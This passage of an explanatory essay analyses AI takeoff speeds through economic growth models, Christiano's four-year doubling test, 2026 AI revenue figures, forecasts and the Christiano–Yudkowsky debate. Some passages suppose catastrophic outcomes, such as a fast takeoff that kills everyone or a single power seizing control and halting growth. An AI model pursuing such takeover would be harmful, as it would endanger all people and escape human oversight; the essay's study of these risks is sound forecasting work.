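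Christiano replied in the comments that he accepted much of the criticism of the data, especially for the years 1 to 1500. Discarding those figures removes evidence for continuous acceleration, but also some of the best evidence against it. He also thought that a series of separate jumps needs more adjustable numbers than a single curve and fits the better data after 1500 badly. Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether β equals 1, when any value above zero leads to infinite output. Garfinkel conceded this but remained suspicious of the extrapolation. He argued that a hyperbola is often the simplest curve that fits a quantity whose growth has recently risen, and that more often than not the rise turns out to have been a change of phase.

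Poor premodern data make this dispute hard to settle. *A note on historical economic growth*, on the blog Cold Takes, calls the record a reasonable though ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. Roodman's own results give some support to the idea of jumps. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile of its predictions. In similar tests, output in 1870 and 1913 fell above the 90th percentile.

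If growth moves in jumps, the table of remaining times has no basis, because an exponent fitted across two sudden changes averages over history and doesn't describe growth during the next one. A takeoff would still be possible. Garfinkel notes that someone who had seen the growth rate jump twice should put the odds of at least one more jump above 50%, though he leaves the exact figure to the reader's prior assumptions.

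Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) had already modelled such jumps, describing history as a succession of economies that each grow at a steady rate until a faster one takes over. In one version, output doubles every 230,000 years under hunting, every 860 years under farming and every 15 years under industry, with a transitional mode between the last two in which it doubles every 58 years. This version misses the data by 1.8% on average, whereas the best hyperbola misses by 10% and reaches infinity in 2004. The modes fit better partly because they have more parameters to adjust. But when fitted only to data up to 1900, the same model predicts that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and it actually grew 37-fold.

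Hanson guessed the speed of the next growth mode by assuming that it would outpace industry by the same factor as in one of the earlier changes of mode. Depending on the change chosen, this gives a doubling time of four years, one year, five weeks or about 18 days. With a doubling time of four years there would be no late stage, since output would never double within a year. Thousandfold growth would take a decade with a doubling time of one year, a year with five weeks, and six months with 18 days. Hanson preferred another version of the model, in which old and new modes can help or replace each other. That version gives a next doubling time of between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks.

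Once the new mode has taken over, growth is very fast but no longer accelerates, unlike at the end of a hyperbola. People might therefore have time to get used to annual doublings, though hardly to fortnightly ones. The change to the new mode could come with little notice. In Hanson's illustration of a mode that doubles every 2.3 weeks, the growth rate rises by less than 0.4% in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. By 2047, the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the two million years up to 2040. The extra growth increases more than fifteenfold from one year to the next, and if it keeps rising like that, the first one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete. This would be a fast takeoff, unless the world economy was already growing by nearly a fifth each year. A milder change of mode could still be a slow takeoff, depending on how quickly the new part of the economy outgrows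 the old one.

### What would stop the curve

Something has to end hyperbolic growth before output becomes infinite, and the late stage depends partly on whether that obstacle limits how fast the economy can grow or how large it can get.

Delays limit how quickly the later doublings can follow. The hyperbolic equation treats innovation as a continuous flow that reaches the whole world at once. Roodman thinks this may be close enough to the truth when growth is 1% a year, but perhaps not when it is 1% an hour. People have to build factories and try out new methods before anyone can use the results. If β is 1 but no doubling can take less than six months, a thousandfold increase in output after the first one-year doubling takes five years instead of one. Such a limit is the best reason to expect the late stage to last longer than the table shows.

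Bottlenecks could slow growth even earlier. Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, points out that almost all production needs many inputs, such as land, energy, specialised labour and regulatory approval. When one input becomes much cheaper, the others hold output back. When he wrote, for example, computers were quickly getting cheaper, but training people who understood both computers and the businesses that used them was not. For a single technology to cause very fast growth, it would have to improve almost all forms of capital, including the least attractive investment that anyone still makes. Hanson doubted that any one technology could do this quickly, but thought an accumulation of many might do it in about a century and a half. AI that could do all human work would remove the training bottleneck, but not those in land, energy or regulation. If these ease only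 slowly, growth might stay at 20% or 30% for many years, lengthening the interim, or it might never reach 100%.

Roodman regards the finite flow of usable energy from the sun and the Earth's interior as an effective ceiling on what an economy on Earth can produce. When he added natural resources to his model and let economic activity deplete them, output still exploded, but the resources then ran out and output fell almost immediately to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, partly because the model does not let people change their behaviour as the collapse approaches.

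A ceiling on output barely changes how long the remaining growth takes. If β is 1 and output can grow only sixteenfold after the first one-year doubling, it reaches the ceiling in a little over eleven months, compared with twelve months to reach infinity without a ceiling. The exact height of the ceiling also makes little difference. On the curve that Roodman fitted to history, world output is $500 trillion in 2037, about seven times its 2019 level. It reaches $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and $1.9 quintillion eleven months later. Output grows about sixtyfold in those eleven months, so even a sixtyfold error in estimating a ceiling in that range would shift the end of growth by less than a year.

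## When a small AI sector overtakes the rest of the economy

A hyperbola describes the world economy accelerating as a whole. But AI starts as a small industry in an economy that grows by about 3% a year, and the post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* argues that this could make the four-year test hard to pass. It divides output into the part that AI drives and everything else, with the AI part growing faster and faster until it overtakes the rest. For most of that time, the AI part is too small to have much effect on total output. A takeoff could therefore be slow in terms of technology but fast in terms of output, because AI would have no major effect on the economy until it was about to become transformative.

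The objection doesn't depend on a sudden breakthrough. If a sector starts at a thousandth of the size of the rest of the economy and grows at a constant percentage rate, it will be less than a tenth of that size for two thirds of the time it takes to catch up.

### The human-plus-AI model

Christiano answered in the comments with a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. (At one point he calls this the "perfect complements" model, evidently a slip.) In the table, human output stays at 1, while AI output starts at 1/81 and triples every year.

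| Start of year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/81 | 1.01 | 2% |
| 1 | 1/27 | 1.04 | 7% |
| 2 | 1/9 | 1.11 | 20% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 5 | 3 | 4 | |

The first one-year doubling begins at the start of year 4, when AI produces as much as people do. Total output is then 1.98 times its level four years earlier, so this series narrowly fails the test. But human output would normally grow too, and growth of half a percent a year is enough for the series to pass. If human output grows by 3% a year, the four-year doubling ends about ten weeks before the one-year doubling begins.

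More generally, suppose AI output multiplies by g each year while human output stays at 1. If AI output is A at the start of a year, total output doubles within that year when 1 + gA ≥ 2(1 + A). The first one-year doubling therefore begins when A reaches 1/(g − 2). A four-year doubling is complete by then only if g + 2/g⁴ ≤ 3, so g can be at most 2.97. If human output grows 3% a year, the limit rises to about 3.2. Christiano's rule of thumb is that the takeoff is slow if AI output grows less than threefold a year and fast if it grows more.

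| Yearly factor for AI output | AI output when the one-year doubling begins | Rise in total output over the previous four years | Growth in the last three of those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 2 | 2.85-fold | 17%, 36%, 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 1.98-fold | 7%, 20%, 50% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.50-fold | 2%, 9%, 33% |

A factor of 2.5 clearly passes, with an interim of about eight months, and a factor of 4 clearly fails. Another comment in the thread restates the model with AI output doubling every year, to match the doubling of output in the test. If human output grows more slowly than that, total output never quite doubles within a year, and the test does not apply.

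A takeoff in this model gives much less warning than one that follows a smooth hyperbola. On the hyperbola with β = 1, growth passes 5% a year about 16 years before the first four-year doubling is complete. When AI output triples yearly and human output grows by 3%, growth passes 5% only about four years before that doubling is complete. In the three years before the first one-year doubling begins, growth is barely above 10%, then 23%, then 52%. A few large countries have managed 10% on their own during a boom. So this takeoff counts as slow, but world output figures would look plainly abnormal for only about two years before the one-year doubling began.

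The late stage, however, is less abrupt than under hyperbolic growth. Total output cannot grow faster than AI output, so if AI output triples every year, total output takes at least about seven and a half months to double. The last doublings can take weeks only if the growth of AI output itself speeds up.

### When people and AI need each other

Perfect substitution is an extreme assumption. Christiano expected some complementarity, meaning that people and AI together produce more than the sum of what each would produce alone. He thought complementarity was massive when he wrote, and that even a modest amount would slow takeoff significantly.

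One way to quantify this is to replace the sum H + A with (√H + √A)², where H is human output. The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is then 2 instead of infinite. An AI sector that could produce 0.01 on its own raises total output from 1 to 1.21, compared with 1.01 in the additive model. AI's effects appear earlier and build up over a longer period. If the AI sector triples every year, total output rises fourfold in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins, and the highest yearly growth factor for the AI sector that still gives a slow takeoff rises from about 3 to 5.6.

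Christiano thought complementarity might come from horizon length, the length of the tasks a system can handle. If AI can do hour-long tasks before month-long ones, people remain valuable for the longer work. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that this effect alone would produce an unambiguously slow takeoff. In the same comment, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 40–50%, with almost all of it in worlds close to the boundary between fast and slow.

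A commenter on *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* thinks complementarity is low enough to ignore in practice, and cites Amdahl's law. This rule from computing holds that speeding up one part of a process saves only the time that part used to take, so the slow parts soon account for most of the total time. If a person has to approve every step, even a very fast machine is limited to human speed, and most of the gain comes when the person is removed. The commenter adds that they would consider slow takeoff likely if they changed their mind about complementarity.

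Amdahl's law doesn't obviously support this conclusion. Suppose all production needs every kind of task in fixed proportions, AI does its tasks at negligible cost, and people move to the tasks that remain. Once AI does half of the tasks, people can do twice as much of the other half, so output doubles. It doubles again when the share left to people falls to a quarter. If AI takes over an equal number of tasks each year, output follows the hyperbola with β = 1, and the takeoff is slow if automating all the tasks takes at least four years. If it takes eight years or more, the interim is two years.

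The commenter's view therefore depends on the stronger claim that AI is of little use in a job until it can do the whole job. That may be true where supervising the AI costs nearly as much as doing the work, but it is harder to believe of the whole economy, because people already divide most production into separate tasks.

### Partial automation in recent growth models

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) suggests that people and machines could be complements early in a takeoff and substitutes later. In its model, firms collect data as they produce, and the data let capital take over more tasks. Capital and labour may well be complements at any fixed level of automation. But as data and capital accumulate, capital takes over more tasks and comes to dominate production, and substitution within each task outweighs complementarity between tasks. Accumulating only data or only capital gives finite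 growth, but accumulating both can make output infinite in finite time. If this is right, Christiano's sum describes the end of a takeoff better than the beginning, and growth in the early years would be higher than his model predicts.

The outcome depends on how quickly automation spreads, and economists disagree about whether it can spread fast enough to overcome bottlenecks. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) surveys the debate. Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas, but slowly improving labour holds growth back because the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one. In separate work, Jones makes a similar argument about "weak links", the tasks that improve least. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can run away despite bottlenecks, provided that automation advances fast enough.

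In the fixed-proportions example, suppose AI takes over ten percentage points of all tasks each year but can never do the last fifth. Output levels off at five times its starting value. It grows fastest in the final year of automation, rising by half as people's share of tasks falls from 30% to 20%. Output doubles within four years but never within one, so the test can't determine whether the takeoff is slow.

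Physical work is the obvious candidate for that last fifth. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds physical tasks to an economic model of AGI and assumes that some of them are bottlenecks. In this model, a task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires ever more of it or makes each further unit of it ever more valuable. When computing power is finite, human labour can survive merely because some tasks are very expensive to automate. When computing power grows without limit, human labour survives if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate at any finite cost. This second condition is hard to meet, because a robot that is clumsy and costly today only delays the automation of a task.

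None of these models settles whether a takeoff would pass the four-year test. But they undermine the original objection's assumption that AI's effect on output is proportional to the AI sector's size. If AI can do many tasks but not all, a small AI sector can raise total output by more than its own sales. The length of time the economy spends in that condition then matters more than any single growth factor.

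### When AI works mostly on AI

The human-plus-AI model also assumes that AI output grows by the same factor every year. Christiano expected AI research to push that factor both up and down.

Only a small minority of workers do AI research, but nearly all AI systems might work on AI, because AI labour is more flexible and pay in the field has risen sharply. Christiano considered a case in which half of all AI output goes back into AI research. Progress would then begin to speed up noticeably once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions. High wages in AI research weaken this argument somewhat, since they mean that each existing researcher already counts as more than one average worker.

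Suppose AI output triples each year until it reaches a ninth of human output, then grows sixfold a year. The first one-year doubling of total output begins about five months after the change, when total output is only about a quarter higher than it was four years earlier. This takeoff is therefore fast, but because AI output grew at the threshold rate until shortly before the doubling began, a test based on its past growth would have placed the takeoff on the boundary between slow and fast.

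Christiano listed several effects that work against such a speed-up. AI research needs computers and large training runs as well as labour, so doubling the number of researchers would not double its results. A larger number of researchers would also duplicate more of one another's work. And part of AI's recent growth comes from rapidly rising investment, which is hard to keep multiplying once companies spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

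Two recent papers analyse these limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) starts from a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, then accounts for inputs that could run short. Better models may help little if people still have to do some of the research, or if companies lack the computing power to run experiments, use the models as researchers and train their successors.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency gains let the same computers run more automated researchers, while capability gains let the systems do more. For each kind, the model uses the number of times the result doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If that number is below one, each advance adds too little to research to keep up the pace, so growth slows. Capability gains without efficiency gains leave the number of automated researchers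 fixed, and a fixed number cannot sustain exponential growth in this model. If AI can do only some of the research, people become the limiting factor.

According to *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), which reviews this literature, automated AI research leads to explosive growth only under demanding conditions. But those are the conditions for growth without end. To push a takeoff over the threefold line, AI research has to raise the growth factor for only a year or two, when AI begins to matter to total output. A feedback loop could do that even if it later ran out of computing power.

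### Revenue against the threefold line

Christiano thought the biggest question was probably how large AI revenue would be before transformative AI arrived. He guessed that this revenue was then in the billions of dollars and growing two- to fourfold a year. If it reached tens of trillions first, he thought a slow takeoff was very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, whether takeoff was slow would depend strongly on how people valued speculative investments in AGI.

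The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest AI developers, is now in that lower range. Both companies report a run rate, which projects recent sales over a full year. The Standard's *OpenAI tops US25 billion in annualized revenue The Information reports* says that OpenAI's run rate was $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 and passed $25 billion in February 2026, though Reuters could not verify these figures. In August, Semafor's *OpenAI annual revenue set to top $40 billion* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the run rate was about to pass $40 billion.

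News outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion in September, but Mills (2026) corrected the figure to $50 billion in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*. Unnamed sources in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) said it was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal outlook.

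Anthropic's figures are better documented because the company went public. Its revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). Its revenue run rate passed $65 billion by the end of July, according to a single source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B* reports the company's own later figures of about $71 billion on 30 September and $81 billion a month later.

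Quarterly revenue is another point of comparison. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue nearly tripled in a year, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic's was $16.96 billion, up from $11.56 billion in the second quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). The table converts all these figures to yearly growth factors.

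| Measure | Period | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, annual revenue | 2024 to 2025 | 11.9 |
| Anthropic, revenue for January to September | 2025 to 2026 | about 13 |
| Anthropic, quarterly revenue | Second to third quarter of 2026 | 4.6 |
| Anthropic, run rate | End of July to end of October 2026 | at most 2.4 |
| OpenAI, quarterly revenue | Third quarter of 2025 to third quarter of 2026 | nearly 3 |
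| OpenAI, run rate | End of 2025 to end of September 2026 | 3.1 |
| OpenAI, run rate | End of 2025 to end of November 2026 | 2.5 |

Over a full year, the two companies together are well above the line. They took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, between five and six times as much as a year earlier. Over the most recent months, the answer depends on the months and measure chosen. Two flat months took OpenAI from just above the line to clearly below it. Anthropic's growth is slowing too, but Mint's *Anthropic says it is profitable* reports that one person at Anthropic's investor day said the company expected a run rate of $110 billion by the end of the year, which would put it back above the line.

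PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026) puts the world economy at $117.2 trillion. The two companies' latest run rates add up to $131 billion, or 0.11% of that. If this were AI output and it tripled every year, year 0 of the first table would fall in early 2029, growth of 20% a year would not start until 2031, and the first one-year doubling would begin in early 2033. If it grew fivefold every year, the one-year doubling would begin in mid-2030, after a single year of growth above 10%, and the takeoff would be fast. These dates extrapolate at least three and a half years ahead from two companies' revenue, and a small difference in the growth factor changes whether the takeoff is slow or fast.

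Revenue is also a poor measure of AI output, partly because companies record it differently. When a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can record the full $100 and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Mills explains that the $70 billion figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method. The difference matters because almost half of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came through the cloud businesses of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026).

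Sales can also change when the work AI does stays the same. Five customers provided about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement*). Large technology companies among its customers have been pushing their staff to use in-house tools. If one switches, Anthropic's revenue falls, but the amount of AI work may stay the same. OpenAI has cut its prices aggressively, so use could be growing even if its run rate is flat. Work that AI does inside the companies that build it brings in no revenue, although this work is the most likely to speed up AI development. Anthropic reports that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September.

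Other distortions make AI's contribution look too large. If a firm spends $100 on AI and cuts $100 from its wage bill, world output rises only if the dismissed workers produce something elsewhere, which the additive model assumes.

Complementarity also lowers the limit on early AI revenue growth. In the version with an elasticity of 2, suppose customers pay for AI according to what an extra unit of it adds to output. While AI is small, its revenue then grows only as the square root of what it could produce alone. If revenue tripled each year, this stand-alone output would be growing ninefold, well above the limit of 5.6. The threefold limit for output therefore becomes a limit of about 2.4-fold for early revenue. Someone who expects complementarity to slow the takeoff cannot also treat threefold growth in today's revenue as the boundary.

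## Historical precedents and forecasts for the four-year test

Past growth and present forecasts leave it uncertain whether a takeoff would pass the four-year test. World output has broken the four-to-one rule twice on record, both times near the beginning of farming. Estimates of the probability of a fast takeoff range from about 30% to 85%.

### Two breaks near the start of farming

In April 2020, AI Impacts examined whether a takeoff faster than Christiano's slow takeoff would be unprecedented. It took estimates of world output from Wikipedia, most of them from a dataset that the economist J. Bradford DeLong published in 1998, and checked whether output had followed the four-to-one rule at each date.

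AI Impacts found two exceptions. Output doubled between 4,000 BC and 3,000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, with no earlier doubling on record that took 24,000 years or less. AI Impacts is less sure of this older case because the early records are sparse. Towards the end of the preceding period, output grew by $0.6 billion in 15,000 years, and it had to grow by $1.8 billion to double. At that pace, doubling would take about 45,000 years, or longer if growth had been slower before.

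The doubling after 1300 would have been a third exception if not for an earlier doubling. AI Impacts considers it a brief acceleration and perhaps a different kind of case, because some of the growth recovered earlier losses.

Christiano's list of doublings in *Hyperbolic growth* shows no change that abrupt. Starting from AD 0, the first eight doublings took 1,000, 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years. The doubling time never fell by more than a factor of three from one to the next, so the Industrial Revolution fits the rule. But he counted doublings end to end from a fixed date, so the spurt after 1300 is hidden within the 600-year doubling that ended in 1570. AI Impacts' method, which tries every starting date, would have caught it.

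In May 2020 AI Impacts added a note that the spreadsheet behind the study's search was "temporarily wrong", and the note was still there after the page's last revision that September. Readers can use the doubling times to check the two exceptions by hand, but not to rule out others.

The underlying figures are also weak. The early estimates seem to combine guesses about population with an assumption that output per person hardly changed, so "world output" in 4,000 BC is mostly a population estimate. Garfinkel doubted the standard population figures for these millennia.

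Errors in timing could move the break, but only errors in the output totals could remove it. Suppose output stood still from 10,000 BC to 8,000 BC and then doubled by 4,000 BC. The thousand-year doubling would then have the required 4,000-year doubling before it. But that 4,000-year doubling would itself need a 16,000-year doubling before it, at a time when output was taking about 45,000 years to double.

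### What a repeat would look like

Christiano first described his threshold as "roughly set to break any plausible quantitative historical precedent". When a commenter pointed him to the AI Impacts result, he agreed that this description was wrong. He no longer remembered exactly how he had picked the number, but thought he had probably looked at the same data series and so had not designed the threshold to be much more abrupt than history. He expected better data to make the early accelerations look less abrupt. He also reworded his description to compare a fast takeoff to the agricultural revolution happening ten thousand times faster.

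Dividing every period in the record by a thousand shows how such a takeoff would look. The later break becomes a six-year doubling followed immediately by a one-year doubling. World output grows by 12% a year for six years, about four times the present rate, and then by 100% in one year. Output rises by only 59% in the four years before the one-year doubling, so the takeoff fails the test, yet people would have had six years of growth unlike anything in the modern record. If the older break is scaled so that its 6,000-year doubling lasts one year, the doubling before it takes about seven and a half years, which is growth of nearly 10% a year.

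So in these precedents, growth fails the test only narrowly. The doubling time drops about sixfold in one and seven-and-a-half-fold in the other, whereas going straight from the present doubling time of about 20 years to one year would be a twentyfold drop. The record could be missing sharper drops, though. If population had doubled in two centuries and then stood still for eight, estimates a thousand years apart would show only a thousand-year doubling.

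How often the rule breaks depends on which events are counted. On the figures Roodman used, world output doubled about fifteen times between 10,000 BC and 2019, and the rule broke twice, which makes a fast takeoff look unlikely. But most of those doublings involved no change in how people produced things. If we count only the two great changes, farming and industry, the rule broke in one of two cases, the shift to farming. This second count is more relevant for anyone who expects AI to replace human labour, but two cases are too few to support much confidence.

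### What the participants in the debate expect

Christiano later recalled giving fast takeoff a 30% chance when he wrote his 2018 post. His estimate was still near that around the end of 2021, when he debated Yudkowsky, and he put 10–20% on the more extreme kind of world Yudkowsky imagines. He gave similar odds to several other strange outcomes, such as a single power taking control and halting growth before output ever doubles in four years, which would be neither a slow takeoff nor a fast one.

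In early 2023, he moved to 40–50% in the comments on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, mostly for borderline takeoffs. By then his probability for sudden jumps had fallen below 10%, so he had become more doubtful that a takeoff would pass the test but more confident that it would be gradual. He also thought the result might depend on how one values AI research relative to other mental work, since some reasonable measures of output could show a slow takeoff and others a fast one.

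Daniel Kokotajlo, whose two scenarios showed that the test can mislead, gave a 70% probability to a fast takeoff in the intuitive sense during the same debate, and about 85% to one as defined by the four-year test. Soon after OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024, he wrote that recent progress had strengthened his view by making timelines look shorter. He expects output to double in a year or less once superintelligence exists. For takeoff to count as slow, weaker systems would have to spread through the economy and double its output first, and they would have little time to do so if superintelligence is only a few years away.

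If superintelligence is three years off and the one-year doubling begins when it arrives, the economy passes the four-year test only if output grows by about 25% a year from now until then, assuming it grew by 3% a year before now. With two years left, it would need to grow by 37% a year. The weak point is the assumption that superintelligence raises output at once. If building factories and power stations takes several years, the four-year doubling could finish after superintelligence arrives but before the one-year doubling begins.

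Kokotajlo's 85% drew on an argument by Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bensinger set out how he thought Yudkowsky would assess the prediction, and Yudkowsky affirmed it. On this view the chance of passing is far below 30% because passing takes so many things at once:

- Output has to double within a year at some point, and within four years before that.
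- AI able to produce the four-year doubling has to be technically possible before the world ends.
- Such AI must not lead to superintelligence in under four years, and superintelligence must not arrive by another route in that time.
- Researchers have to choose to develop it, and businesses have to use it for a wide range of large gains.
- Regulators have to allow all this.

Long lists of conditions tend to make any outcome look improbable. A fast takeoff also requires a one-year doubling, so that condition doesn't count against passing the four-year test in particular. Many of the other conditions would come true together. If AI well short of superintelligence could earn trillions of dollars, companies would have a strong incentive to build it, sell it and lobby for permission. Five independent conditions with a probability of 80% each have a joint probability of 33%, but if they all depend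 on one underlying fact, the joint probability stays near 80%. Bensinger anticipated this reply and wrote that Yudkowsky would see the assumptions needed to get several conditions at once as somewhere between unsupported speculation and a contradiction of the evidence so far.

Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether AI will spend several years valuable enough to double output but unable to quickly produce something far stronger. Christiano thinks it probably will, and Yudkowsky thinks that would take an unlikely coincidence.

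### The Metaculus questions

Larger groups have answered similar questions on Metaculus. WilliamKiely (2020) added *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output*, which is only about whether output will double within some four-year period before 2050. *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed, will World GDP grow by at* (Metaculus, 2020) is about growth after human-level AI. The figures in the table are from October 2025.

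| Question | Forecasters | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling | 222 | 57% |
| Eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling | 45 | 61% |
| Any four-year doubling before 2050 | 92 | 43% |
| A year of at least 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI | 174 | 58% |

The forecast on the main question has hardly changed. It was 57% in both December 2024, with a range of 43% to 67%, and April 2025, with a range of 40% to 65%. Only one new forecaster had joined by October, so the number is weak evidence of how forecasters view recent AI. Metaculus' eight-year question, which covers the longer doublings, is at 61%, but so few people have answered it that the four-point difference is meaningless.

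The forecast for the 2050 question has moved more. Metaculus showed 34.4% in December 2024, with a range of 5% to 50%, and the figure rose to 43% within a year. The number of forecasters only went from 91 to 92, so the rise must come mainly from changed answers or from how the site weights them. These forecasts predate most of the growth in AI revenue during 2026.

The answers are inconsistent if taken at face value. Unless output has fallen beforehand, a one-year doubling always produces a four-year doubling too, as the short run-up series showed. Any takeoff before 2050, slow or fast, would therefore make the third statement in the table true, and forecasters gave that only a 43% chance. So the 57% can't be the chance of a slow takeoff by 2050, and makes more sense as the chance of passing the test if output ever doubles within a year. On that reading, the chance of a one-year doubling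 by 2050 that passes the test is at most 25% (57% of 43%), and the chance of one that fails is at most about 18%. These numbers also imply that, more likely than not, output won't double within four years by 2050.

The typical forecaster also expected the economic signal to come after AGI. The median forecast for the first year in which output is 25% above every previous year was 3.4 years after AGI, with a range from 1.6 years before it to 13.7 years after. Growth of 25% is well above the 19% annual average of a four-year doubling. Christiano, by contrast, expected weaker AI to transform the economy before AGI arrived. A takeoff can pass the four-year test even if AGI comes first, but the warning would then come only after AGI had arrived.

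### What economists forecast

Economists expect far less growth, even from very capable AI. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of economists, AI professionals, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and asked for forecasts of American growth under several scenarios. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, at no greater cost and with equal reliability. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

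The table shows median forecasts of yearly growth in 2045–2049 under the rapid scenario, with the medians of the respondents' 10th and 90th percentiles. The last column gives the doubling time at the forecast median.

| Group | Median | 10th to 90th percentile | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% | 20 years |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% | 18 years |
| General public | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% | 16 years |
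| AI experts | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% | 13 years |

If output doubled over four of these five years and did not grow in the other, growth would average almost 15% a year across all five. In every group, the typical respondent's 90th-percentile forecast was well below that. On these forecasts, AI could outdo people at most tasks and still produce neither a slow takeoff nor a fast one, because output would not double within four years, let alone one.

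Economists' reasons for expecting growth to stay near its historical path included slow adoption, ageing populations and infrastructure shortages. The experts as a whole disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. If that is the main disagreement, further advances in AI will not settle it by themselves, and it will last until growth either picks up or fails to.

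The survey provides limited evidence about the four-year test. It covers one country and two five-year periods, 2025–2029 and 2045–2049, so it would miss a boom in the 2030s that had ended by 2045. Karger and colleagues also capped growth at 10% when they pooled the individual forecasts, so that a few outliers wouldn't dominate. The AI experts' pooled 90th percentile reaches that cap in both periods, and some respondents' forecasts were far above it. Output must grow about 19% a year to double in four years, so the pooled results can't show how much probability any respondent gives to such a doubling.

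These numbers are hard to reconcile with the 58% that Metaculus users gave to a year of 30% growth. One year of 30% growth and four years of 4% would average nearly 9% a year, above the economists' typical 90th percentile. Metaculus users choose their own questions and may be more interested in explosive growth than most economists. But some specialists agree with them. Karger and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at roughly one in two if AI can broadly substitute for human labour.

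### Forecasts that nobody may be able to score

Waiting may not settle this disagreement, because some of the people who expect a fast takeoff also expect it to kill everyone, leaving nobody to publish output figures or score forecasts. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky expected growth to look ordinary until then. Metaculus stops taking forecasts on its main question in 2030 and plans to resolve it in 2050. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* suggests counting what machines produce after people are gone, which would keep the definition usable but would not help settle a bet.

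This distorts the incentives of honest forecasters. Suppose that, given a takeoff, someone puts 30% on passing the test, 10% on failing it with people still alive, and 60% on failing it in a catastrophe. If only the worlds with survivors count, and people survive whenever the test is passed, this person gets the best expected score by answering 30 out of 40, or 75%, instead of 30%. A crowd of such forecasters could put 75% on slow takeoff while believing it unlikely. Nobody knows how many Metaculus users reason this way, so the size of the distortion is unknown.

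The timing of the evidence adds to the bias, because a pass is more likely to be recorded than a failure. The test is passed as soon as output completes a four-year doubling with no one-year doubling before it, possibly years before the late stage. A failure shows up only after output has doubled within a year, when the most dangerous period may already have begun.

Bets have the same problem. One LessWrong commenter offered to bet at two to one that Christiano's prediction would prove false, but warned that "doomsday correlations" would make the terms hard to write. A bettor gains nothing from winning if the outcome that wins the bet also kills them. The optimist can pay first and get the money back with interest if the world survives, though the bet then also depends on how much each side values having money sooner.

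A 2020 poll on LessWrong, the discussion site that has hosted much of this debate, asked readers how likely AGI was to cause a catastrophe if a four-year doubling came before the first one-year doubling. This question separates the danger from the order of the doublings, although nobody would score this forecast after a catastrophe either. To know how much passing the test lowers the risk, one also needs the risk if it fails. Ignoring futures in which output never doubles within a year, consider someone who puts the overall risk at 20% and the chance of passing at 60%. If they put the risk after a pass at 15%, they must put it at 27.5% after a fail. If they put it at 20% after a pass, they must also put it at 20% after a fail, and the test result doesn't change their estimate of the risk.

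## Whether AI could become dangerous before output accelerates

Passing the four-year test is reassuring only if output accelerates before AI becomes dangerous. In his 2018 post, Christiano argued for expecting this order, based on weaker versions of powerful AI. Kokotajlo argued against that conclusion in 2020. In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the post almost paragraph by paragraph and then debated it with Christiano.

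### The argument from weaker versions

Christiano's argument has three steps:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, because worse versions are easier to build.
2. The slightly worse AI would itself transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.
3. The incredibly intelligent AI will therefore arrive in a world that weaker AI has already transformed.

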